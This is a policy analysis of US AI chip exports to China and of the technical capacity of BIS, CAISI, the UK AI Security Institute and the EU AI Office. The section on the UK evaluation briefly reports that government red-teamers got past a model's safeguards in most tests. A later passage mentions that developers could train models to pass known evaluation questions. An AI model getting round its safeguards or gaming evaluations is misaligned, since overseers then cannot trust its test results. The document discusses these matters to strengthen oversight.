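Washington had tried a similar bargain with the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules and which is roughly one-sixth as powerful as the H200. The administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025, then agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. By late August it had not published a regulation setting out this arrangement, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the chips, citing security concerns, and about 700,000 H20s meant for China sat idle (The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*).

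### The January 2026 rule

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, so it normally refused them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for some chips. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it was already on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily and AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, while Nvidia's B200 is too powerful.

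The exporter must also meet these conditions:

| Subject | What the exporter must show |
|---|---|
| Volume | the TPP sent to China and Macau is at most 50% of the TPP shipped to US customers for the same product |
| Supply | the sale delays no American order for advanced chips and takes no factory capacity from American buyers |
| Performance | an independent US laboratory has tested every shipment |
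| Use | no military or weapons use, and no access for banned parties |
| Security | the buyer's physical security and know-your-customer procedures |
| Remote users | a list of intended users from China and seven other countries who will rent the chips |

The volume limit allows more exports than it appears to, because it is based on all American sales since the chip's launch. An exporter that had delivered 1.2 million H200s to American customers could send 600,000 to China. The allowance probably started high, since the H200 had been on sale long before the rule, but it grows slowly once American buyers switch to newer chips.

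The supply condition is strict as written but hard to check. In December 2025, Nvidia told Chinese clients that it planned to add production capacity for the H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Officials cannot judge whether that capacity would otherwise have made newer chips for Americans without production plans that only Nvidia and its manufacturer have.

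The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. It chooses a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the licence application. This is a good check against mislabelled chips, but it does not cover what the buyer does afterwards.

BIS relies on the buyer's answers, which the exporter passes on. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will transfer the weights of models trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. Read literally, this would stop cloud customers from publishing their models without that permission, although many Chinese developers publish theirs. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by any method it finds appropriate, but American officials cannot enter a data centre in China without Beijing's consent. The rule adds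 no new penalty, so false certifications fall under existing export law.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. Mondaq (2026) reported in January that Congress was about to give the agency at least $10 million to enforce its controls on advanced chips.

Only exports from the United States qualify, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, where the laboratory tests them and customs collects the 25%. Trump imposed the charge as a tariff on imported chips in two narrow performance bands, which match the H200 and the MI325X. Chips for American data centres, research and several other domestic uses are exempt. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the money when the chips arrive.

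The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. Alibaba could therefore get a licence more easily for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Johor, Malaysia, although American inspectors could more easily visit the one in Johor.

### Approvals and deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export law to publish licence records, which are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26%, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS may still have been reviewing some of the remaining requests.

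Tencent and ByteDance each had approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips, some through subsidiaries, and Alibaba had approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips. The records list these orders as "not shipped" (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*).

The public figures measure different things at different times:

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
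| December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 chips | BIS approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips |
| May 2026 | none | H200 deliveries |
| 14 July 2026 | "very few" | shipments under licences for the H200 and its equivalents |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China |
| November 2026 | about 600,000 chips | H200s stored in Hong Kong |
| 17 November 2026 | none from then on | Nvidia's shipments of licensed Hopper chips |

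The approvals are consistent with the July statement because a licence only permits a sale. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". Larger sales began afterwards. Nvidia's $2.4 billion was about 2% of its revenue that quarter, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the figure also covers Hopper products other than the H200.

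The Hong Kong stockpile is harder to reconcile with the other figures. The figure for it comes from two unnamed sources in a Reuters report, which CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost only $4,000. An eight-chip H200 server sold for about $300,000 in mainland China in autumn 2025, or $37,500 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips. It might buy 100,000 if Nvidia charged much less than Chinese dealers.

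Mathur's list includes 225,000 AMD chips, so BIS had approved at most 655,000 of Nvidia's by May. A stockpile of 600,000 would be nearly all of those, although BIS granted more licences by July. The South China Morning Post reported that Kessler's July statement also covered Hong Kong, so licensed chips could only have arrived in such numbers after it. Perhaps Nvidia had shipped many chips without yet counting them as sold, or some came through middlemen, or the sources were wrong.

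Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November. Licensed deliveries to the mainland therefore probably totaled tens of thousands of chips, well under a tenth of what BIS had approved.

CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia gave no reason for ending its shipments. Congress was scrutinising Nvidia's compliance with export controls at the time, and an analyst saw the decision as an attempt to reassure regulators. The decision also cost Nvidia little because Beijing was blocking large imports.

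### Beijing's import policy

China's government began to limit H200 purchases before Washington published its rule. In December 2025 officials held emergency meetings about the chip, and one proposal would have required companies to buy a fixed share of domestic chips with every order. Officials also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and for what, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

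By July 2026 Beijing had decided to allow purchases of H200s in small quantities. Officials told companies they could get permission to buy some for training but should prefer Chinese chips for inference, according to a report cited by CNA. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

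Chinese companies wanted many more H200s than they received. By the end of October 2026, an H200 server cost over 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the export rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Beijing's policy therefore explains the low deliveries after July much better than weak demand does. It explains less of the delay before then, because Nvidia says the American review and licensing process took more than half a year.

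### What the approved chips could train

As an upper bound, suppose a single developer had 900,000 H200s and used them all for one training run lasting 30 days, at 40% utilisation:

900,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is almost twice the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known training run. Counting the 225,000 AMD chips at their higher speed raises the total to about 10^27 FLOP, and training with 8-bit numbers could at most double that total.

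No Chinese developer could come close, mainly because few of the approved chips were delivered. BIS also divided the approvals among many competing companies, clearing the largest known buyers for 150,000 chips each, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Developers rarely combine the two makes in one training run, because the two need different software. Companies also use many of their chips for inference, and utilisation usually falls as a cluster grows.

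| H200s | What the number represents | FLOP in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | roughly all approvals | 9.2 × 10^26 |
| 600,000 | reported Hong Kong stockpile | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| 75,000 | one company's Nvidia approval | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | deliveries to one large company | 1.0 × 10^25 |

A company with 10,000 H200s could do about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in nine months, a fifth of the total used to train Grok 4. It may also have other chips, including older Nvidia models, Chinese chips and smuggled or rented ones.

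### The case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that Chinese developers should build on American technology because China has about half of the world's AI researchers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler made a similar case when it published the rule, saying that H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". There is some evidence that Chinese companies depend on American technology. They prefer CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to the domestic alternatives, and switching would require rewriting software. But dependence gives Washington leverage only if Beijing tolerates it, and Beijing has limited imports to avoid that dependence.

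The second argument is revenue. In August 2025 Huang estimated that China could be a $50 billion market for Nvidia, growing by 50% a year. Actual sales were far smaller, and a 25% tariff on the whole $2.4 billion would have raised $600 million for the government. Nvidia hardly needs the money to stay ahead in research, since its quarterly revenue doubled within a year to $115.8 billion with very little from China.

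Trump argued that H200 sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). The effect depends on what limits Chinese chipmakers. If they lack customers, an imported H200 may take a sale from Huawei. If they lack factory capacity, Huawei sells everything it can make anyway, and imports add to China's computing power.

Estimates of Chinese output suggest a shortage of capacity, but they are weak. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote that Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC would make only 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year, while American companies would deploy over 14 million AI processors. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* explains that the Chinese figure assumed production had not grown since 2024. The figure also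 covered only one chip, so it is a poor guide to output at the end of 2026. James argued in August 2026 that domestic chips had already cornered the Chinese market, but the price of H200 servers had tripled, which suggests that domestic chips still could not meet demand.

Chinese companies also hire foreign factories to make chips for them. Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers after the November 2026 rule and applied for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The halt makes imports more valuable to China in the short run, but it also gives Beijing another reason to reserve part of the market for domestic factories. If Beijing does so, H200 sales will do little to slow those factories.

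### The case against selling

Opponents fear that the chips will strengthen China's armed forces. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the sales risked "turbo-charging China's bid for technological and military dominance". The licensing records give this concern some support, because Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which together had approval for 272,000 chips, are on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly linked to China's military. Eastland and Ford note in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the licences. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, then withdrew that list, and added them again in June.

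Tencent's approval is hard to explain without knowing what BIS asked for in return, even though the list does not itself ban exports and being on it does not prove that a company would use H200s for weapons. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the Commerce Department seriously reviewed the national security risks. The department replied that its rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants (Goel, 2026, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Neither explained in its response how anyone would detect military use inside a Chinese data centre.

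The other objection is that sales would narrow the American lead. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of national shares and Stanford HAI's world total, the United States has about 12.3 million H100-equivalents and China about 1.7 million, a ratio of about seven to one. Another 900,000 chips in China would reduce the ratio to less than five to one, so the approvals were large enough to narrow the lead noticeably. Deliveries so far were too small to do so, since another 100,000 chips would hardly change the ratio.

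The administration says the chips it allows are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). This is fair as a description of raw speed, since a B300 has 3.4 times the TPP of an H200. But buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them, which takes more electricity and networking. Moolenaar argued in the H20 dispute that American officials should compare exports with the best chip China can produce in quantity. By that standard even the H20 was too good to export, and the H200 is much more powerful.

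One proposal was a limit that would stay slightly above China's own capabilities. This would let American companies compete with Huawei without letting Chinese developers do much more than they already can. BIS would need an up-to-date estimate of Chinese chip production and performance from intelligence agencies and its own engineers.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast's AI Overwatch Act would treat chip sales to China somewhat like arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. The approved version would require a licence to export chips above one performance threshold and ban exports of chips above a higher one to China and other countries of concern. It would also let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

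Mast's bill, as introduced, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could act within that time (Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Lawmakers would learn of these sales in advance but would find it harder to stop one the president supports, because he can veto a joint resolution and opponents would then normally need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In 2019 Trump vetoed three such resolutions against arms sales, and Congress failed to override him.

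The bill does not ban the H200. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, regretted this but supported the bill because it would delay H200 sales and stop Blackwell sales for at least two years. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed it as a restriction on the president. Darrell Issa, a Republican, objected that "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted the review to come at the start of the licensing process so that it would not hold up production. That would have let a company learn of political opposition before it built thousands of chips for one customer.

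The version headed for the defence bill would ban Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Trump has repeatedly said he wants to keep those chips from China, so this provision would mostly turn his current policy into law. The bill would also limit remote access to chips in overseas data centres.

A year earlier, Congress had considered a milder measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have required companies to offer AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia and the White House got it removed from the previous defence bill. The condition on American supply in BIS's January rule is similar, but a later administration could drop it without a vote in Congress.

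### The MATCH Act and the defence bill

The MATCH Act would further restrict the chipmaking machines that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments for a set period. The administration would then have to impose the controls on foreign companies itself.

An early version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current text requires them to get American permission instead. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban could have reduced production at existing factories as well as slowing the construction of new ones. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, which gives it and the Dutch government good reason to resist.

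If the equipment controls work, they weaken the case for using H200 sales to slow Chinese chipmakers, because the chipmakers would struggle to expand even if their customers couldn't buy from Nvidia. If allies refuse to cooperate, Chinese factories may replace American tools with tools from other countries, and American toolmakers would lose sales for little benefit.

The House passed its defence bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July 2026 (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The bill had no comparable restrictions on chip exports. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version a week earlier, for reasons unrelated to chips. Congressional leaders later added the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts to the final text alongside the Chip Security Act, but neither chamber had voted on that text by 4 December.

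## Rebuilding technical expertise in government

When BIS licenses chips for China or exempts a buyer in Abu Dhabi, it relies mostly on what exporters and their customers tell it, and it has to judge whether their answers are true. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK AI Security Institute test AI models. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models.

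| Body | Budget | Staff | Power over companies | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | $235 million in fiscal 2026 | 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, 52 of them vacant | refuses licences, imposes fines, blacklists firms | needs better trade databases more than AI chips |
| CAISI | $10 million a year | under a third of the UK institute's | none | mostly tests models on the developers' machines |
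| UK AI Security Institute | about £66 million a year | more than 100 technical specialists in 2025 | none | priority access to public supercomputers |
| EU AI Office | part of the Commission's budget | more than 125 people in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff | demands documents, evaluates models, imposes fines | depends on developers' machines and contractors |

### How many checks BIS can make

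Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. BIS had asked for $303 million in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). For fiscal 2027, it has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS gained 182 positions between 2013 and 2024, but 104 of them went to a new office that protects American supply chains, for example from Chinese software in cars. The division that handles export licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The number of applications it processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, which is an increase from about 114 to 174 per position.

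In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as promised. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 such checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers at embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. If the 25 officers BIS had abroad in 2026 had split those checks evenly, each would have done about 65.

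The Commerce Department's inspector general, who audits BIS, has published figures that allow a comparison with trade. In fiscal 2024 American companies made 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong, and BIS selected 174 for a check after shipment, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026):

1,786,369 / 174 ≈ 10,300 exports per check

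This ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is. The total includes exports of every kind, and BIS tries to pick risky shipments rather than choosing at random. The ratio for AI chips alone could be much better or worse, but the public version of the audit does not include it.

Chip numbers can mislead in the same way, because large buyers keep thousands of chips in one building. BIS had approved about 880,000 chips for China by May 2026, or about 35,000 for each of its 25 officers abroad. Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects. Monthly visits to all of them would take 1,404 checks a year, fewer than BIS already makes worldwide. A proper data-centre inspection takes longer than confirming that a machine tool is in a factory, and BIS must also cover other countries. Even so, with a modest increase in staff, it could probably watch the biggest chip buyers closely wherever the host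 government lets its officers in.

BIS has requested a much larger increase. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, its head, Kessler (2026), told Congress that his enforcement staff have more cases and leads than they can handle. The request would raise enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and officials abroad from 25 to 65. At the current pace, 65 officials could make about 4,200 checks a year.

Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that fines would cover the cost of the new agents. The penalties in BIS's cases rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but one company, the chip-design software firm Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. A case also usually takes four or five years, so much of the work behind the 2025 total probably began before the current leadership arrived.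 Fines vary too much from year to year to be a good way to fund salaries. Relying on them would also favour cases against firms that can pay, as would the proposed whistleblower awards.

### Spreadsheets and missing files

More inspectors will help only if BIS sends them to the right places and keeps a record of what they find. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026) examined checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023, when BIS was trying to keep restricted goods out of Russia and Belarus. BIS specialists chose which shipments to check by searching millions of export records by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack", and they tracked the results in spreadsheets.

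Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know or use BIS's guidelines for choosing high-risk shipments. One looked back 12 months for suspicious transactions, while another looked back as far as five years. Some new employees lacked the security clearance to search certain export systems, so they worked from spreadsheets that colleagues had prepared. BIS's case software, adapted from a system for tracking investigations, could not combine several data sources or suggest which shipments to check.

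Record-keeping was also poor. Of 157 checks that the auditors reviewed, 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the central system. Staff later found documents for 79 of these, but for seven checks they found nothing, not even the report of the visit. An officer's photographs of serial numbers in a data centre cannot help a later investigation if they are lost in a former colleague's email.

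The inspector general had found similar problems in 2020. BIS responded with guides that explained how to enter data but not how to find a suspicious shipment. BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the 2026 audit.

The audit on China covered 642 checks that BIS approved between fiscal 2020 and 2024. Ninety-nine were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. BIS managers did not know this until the auditors told them, partly because the software cannot send reminders and supervisors must open each record separately. In 13 cases with bad or inconclusive results, staff had not added the Chinese companies to the internal watch list that triggers closer scrutiny of later applications.

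The 23 unchecked shipments were worth only $1.75 million in total, about as much as six AI servers, so the direct harm was probably limited. The more serious concern is that BIS now also has to handle monthly reports on chip shipments and customer information from foreign data centres. A few good database engineers might improve its enforcement more than the same number of AI researchers. BIS agreed to monitor open checks better and plans to replace its old systems.

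Other departments have technical specialists who review licence applications, but BIS makes their work harder than necessary. GAO found that Energy Department reviewers did not always know that BIS had written a background report on a foreign buyer, because BIS stored these reports on a separate classified site. Reviewers sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start the formal dispute procedure, where they would see all the information.

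The Defense Department also identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions the agencies had agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, and said the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the transaction. Even if that is correct, the engineers who proposed a condition should have had a chance to explain its purpose.

### Slower licences

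BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 days in fiscal 2023, even though it processed a fifth fewer applications (about 30,500). Senator Elizabeth Warren linked the delays to staff losses in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). However, the 20% loss she cited is for the whole Commerce Department, and she had to ask BIS how many of its own employees had left. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) also names staff turnover as a cause, along with the long government shutdown.

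In BIS's figures, the average was already 60 days in 2024, so most of the measured slowdown came before the change of administration. Exporters describe a much sharper deterioration since then. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 56% of companies said that licences like their pending ones used to take one to three months, while some applications had now been waiting one to two years. The waits reported in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* are also far above the official average, though that survey leans towards chip-related exports.

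The surveys and the official average processing time can both be right. The average covers only applications that BIS has finished, so an application that has been pending for two years does not affect it until it is decided. If BIS approves simple applications quickly and leaves the hardest ones pending, its average will be short. Publishing the number and age of pending applications would show whether this is happening.

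Delays also have causes besides a lack of skill. BIS says it has stopped "rubber-stamping" applications, and Warren cites reports that Kessler holds up some of them to review the documents himself. If one official's reviews are the cause, hiring more engineers will not end the delays. The 2027 request includes $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, but they would mainly support enforcement. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* notes that the request does not mention the backlog.

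### CAISI's expertise and lack of influence

CAISI's budget is small by the standard of the same request, in which BIS's new technical positions would cost about $308,000 each. At that price, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 32 people and leave nothing for travel, software or computing. Its budget has not changed for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year, but he thinks it will eventually need about $100 million.

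CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended. But developers have no legal duty to give CAISI their models, and the rest of the government has no duty to listen to it. In 2026 the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them a few days earlier, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision.

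CAISI's independence weakened during the year. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor stayed for a few months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. By November CAISI had a new name that included "Super Intelligence" but still had no permanent director, and officials had asked it to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

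The account of the informal reporting comes from two unnamed former officials, so it deserves some caution. Some observers think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention, and they may be right, but an evaluator whose findings stay secret is hard to trust because outsiders cannot tell whether it found nothing or had to keep quiet. More money would not solve that problem unless Congress also protected CAISI's right to publish.

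### One British evaluation, step by step

The UK institute has about £66 million a year. The Associated Press puts its budget at eight times CAISI's and Transformer at almost six times. The first figure fits the institute's own number better. It also has more than three times as many staff. Its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, show how this sort of expertise turns into a public result. The institute did the work in 2024 together with CAISI's predecessor:

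1. In November 2023, leading developers agreed at a summit in Bletchley Park to let governments test new models before release. The American institute signed its own agreement with Anthropic in August 2024.
2. Before Anthropic released an upgraded version of the model on 22 October, it gave both institutes access.
3. Specialists tested the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also tried to get around its safeguards, the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.
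4. They compared the results with those of older models, to see what the new one added.
5. The institutes published a joint report on 19 November.

The testers defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using methods that were already public. Finding this out required people who knew how to attack a language model and biologists who could judge whether its answers were dangerous. A lawyer could not have learned it by reading Anthropic's safety policy.

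The evaluation also had limits. The testers had little time, and the report came four weeks after the release. Anthropic had to agree to every step, and neither institute could have delayed the model if it had found something worse.

The UK institute has continued this work with much stronger models. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. This is good evidence that the UK institute is skilled but weaker evidence that CAISI failed, since CAISI could not publish its own assessments and the companies chose what to include.

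The institute also has better connections within its government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. The institute can therefore take its findings to someone who can act on them, even though it cannot order a company to do anything.

### The EU threshold and the Commission's new powers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, but it must still notify the Commission.

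A company that trains a model on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation will cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 29 days. It can calculate this in advance, so it should notify the Commission at about the time it settles its plan, before the training has produced anything. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that honestly calculates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25.

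Once a model is above the threshold, its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models directly or through outside experts, order changes and restrict their sale in the EU.

California and New York chose a threshold ten times higher. The 10,000 H100s in the example would need 293 days to reach it, longer than the nine months that Epoch AI considers the practical limit for a training run.

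| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Enforceable since | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | publish safety information, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
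| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | publish safety information, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

In both states the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts small companies, but it would also exempt a well-funded start-up that trains a very large model before it has much revenue. The European threshold, by contrast, covers many models that are now far behind the frontier, and each takes up some of the AI Office's time. The Commission can raise that threshold without a new law.

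The AI Office probably has enough staff to use its simpler powers. Checking a notification takes some arithmetic and the developer's records of chips, utilisation and time, and the Commission can fine a company that supplies false records. Testing whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks is much harder. Many of the Office's 125 or so employees are lawyers, economists and policy staff, and they also handle research funding and support for European companies.

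The Commission has therefore looked for outside help. In 2025 it offered contracts worth €9.08 million for technical assistance with model evaluations, and it can call on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Contractors can supply rare skills quickly, but the Office still needs a few staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Otherwise it will rely on contractors' claims instead of developers'. The Commission's major cases against technology companies have often taken more than a year, so the first real test of its staff may not finish before late 2027.

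### Paying and borrowing specialists

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that AI testers are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector. The normal US federal pay scale ends a little below $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several hundred thousand dollars, often plus shares.

Governments do not have to match AI companies' pay. The UK institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service and low for an AI company, but it has attracted people from leading laboratories. Some researchers will accept less money for public service, early access to unreleased models or influence on policy. They are less likely to if the government may dismiss their director after four days or forbid them to publish. CAISI could probably gain more from stable leadership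 than from a small pay rise.

A special pay scale would help recruit people who have families and mortgages. American financial regulators already pay above the normal federal scale because they compete with banks for staff. Colleagues on ordinary pay may resent the difference. The cost, however, is small by the standards of the companies these specialists examine. Raising CAISI's budget to $100 million would take less than half of the extra money BIS wants for 2027.

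Kratsios favours "tours of duty", in which specialists serve in government for a limited time. This brings in people who have recently trained large models, and researchers may be more willing to serve for two years than for a whole career. But the government constantly loses experience as specialists leave, a problem the IAEA also faces. BIS could not tell GAO what had happened to its 2016 workforce plan because the employees involved had left. Short-term specialists therefore need permanent colleagues who keep the records and remember why earlier decisions went wrong.

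National laboratories offer longer careers. They have trained and equipped nuclear inspectors for decades, and their staff already have security clearances. The US nuclear-weapons agency began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024, which a private tester could hardly do because the correct answers are secret. Laboratories are less suited to testing commercial products every few weeks because their security rules and contracts slow them down.

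Public computing power matters less for evaluation than for training. Testers normally send questions to a model that runs on the developer's machines, so a small team can test a very large model. But the developer may be able to see the questions and train its next model to pass. A government with its own cluster can develop tests in private, examine models with published weights, and study unpublished models if developers share the weights securely. The UK institute has priority access to public machines such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. In the United States, a bill to make a shared national computing resource for AI researchers permanent had been stuck in committee since March 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

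### Capture and its opposite

Specialists who come from AI companies and expect to return may be lenient with those companies, and may share the industry's assumptions without noticing. Governments therefore have good reason to keep officials away from decisions about former employers, require a waiting period before they return to industry, and have more than one person sign important findings. But these risks do not justify excluding everyone who has worked at a leading developer, because few other people have seen how such a company trains and tests its models.

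American nuclear regulators face a similar problem. They station inspectors permanently at every power plant but move them after a few years, before they become too close to the staff. Rotation means losing some local knowledge, but inspectors can use what they learned at one plant to notice something odd at the next.

The White House removed Burns partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, according to Transformer. A clear rule that kept him out of evaluations of Anthropic would have dealt with a conflict of interest while letting CAISI keep its director. Such a rule would also have been harder to use against an unpopular company.

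BIS may now keep too much distance from industry. It reportedly told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants, and *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes an agency that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. Fewer private conversations give companies fewer chances to lobby, but chip engineers are the first to know what a new product can do. Officials who do not talk to them are likely to write rules that are easy to design around, as happened with the chips Nvidia slowed down for China after October 2022. BIS could hold these conversations with a second official in the room and keep a written record.

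### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

A government short of specialists can leave some of the checking to private audit firms, which can pay market salaries and compete on quality. But a company may choose an auditor that rarely finds problems. BIS's rule for chip sales to China reduces this danger by excluding laboratories with a financial stake in the deal. For AI models, a regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and charging the developer a fixed fee.

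The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which most large developers have signed, calls for independent outside evaluations of the riskiest models. It allows exceptions, for example if a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Because qualified evaluators are so scarce, that exception could matter a lot in the early years.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see much more than a government tester who receives a finished model for a few weeks. They could watch dangerous abilities develop during training and talk to the engineers who worry about them. They could also observe utilisation and running time to check whether a developer is honestly reporting its figure for the EU threshold.

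The usefulness of embedded evaluators depends on terms that the companies can largely set themselves. The most important are who selects and pays the evaluators, whether they can access any project without asking permission, and whether they can report to a government even if the company objects, as an inspector could.

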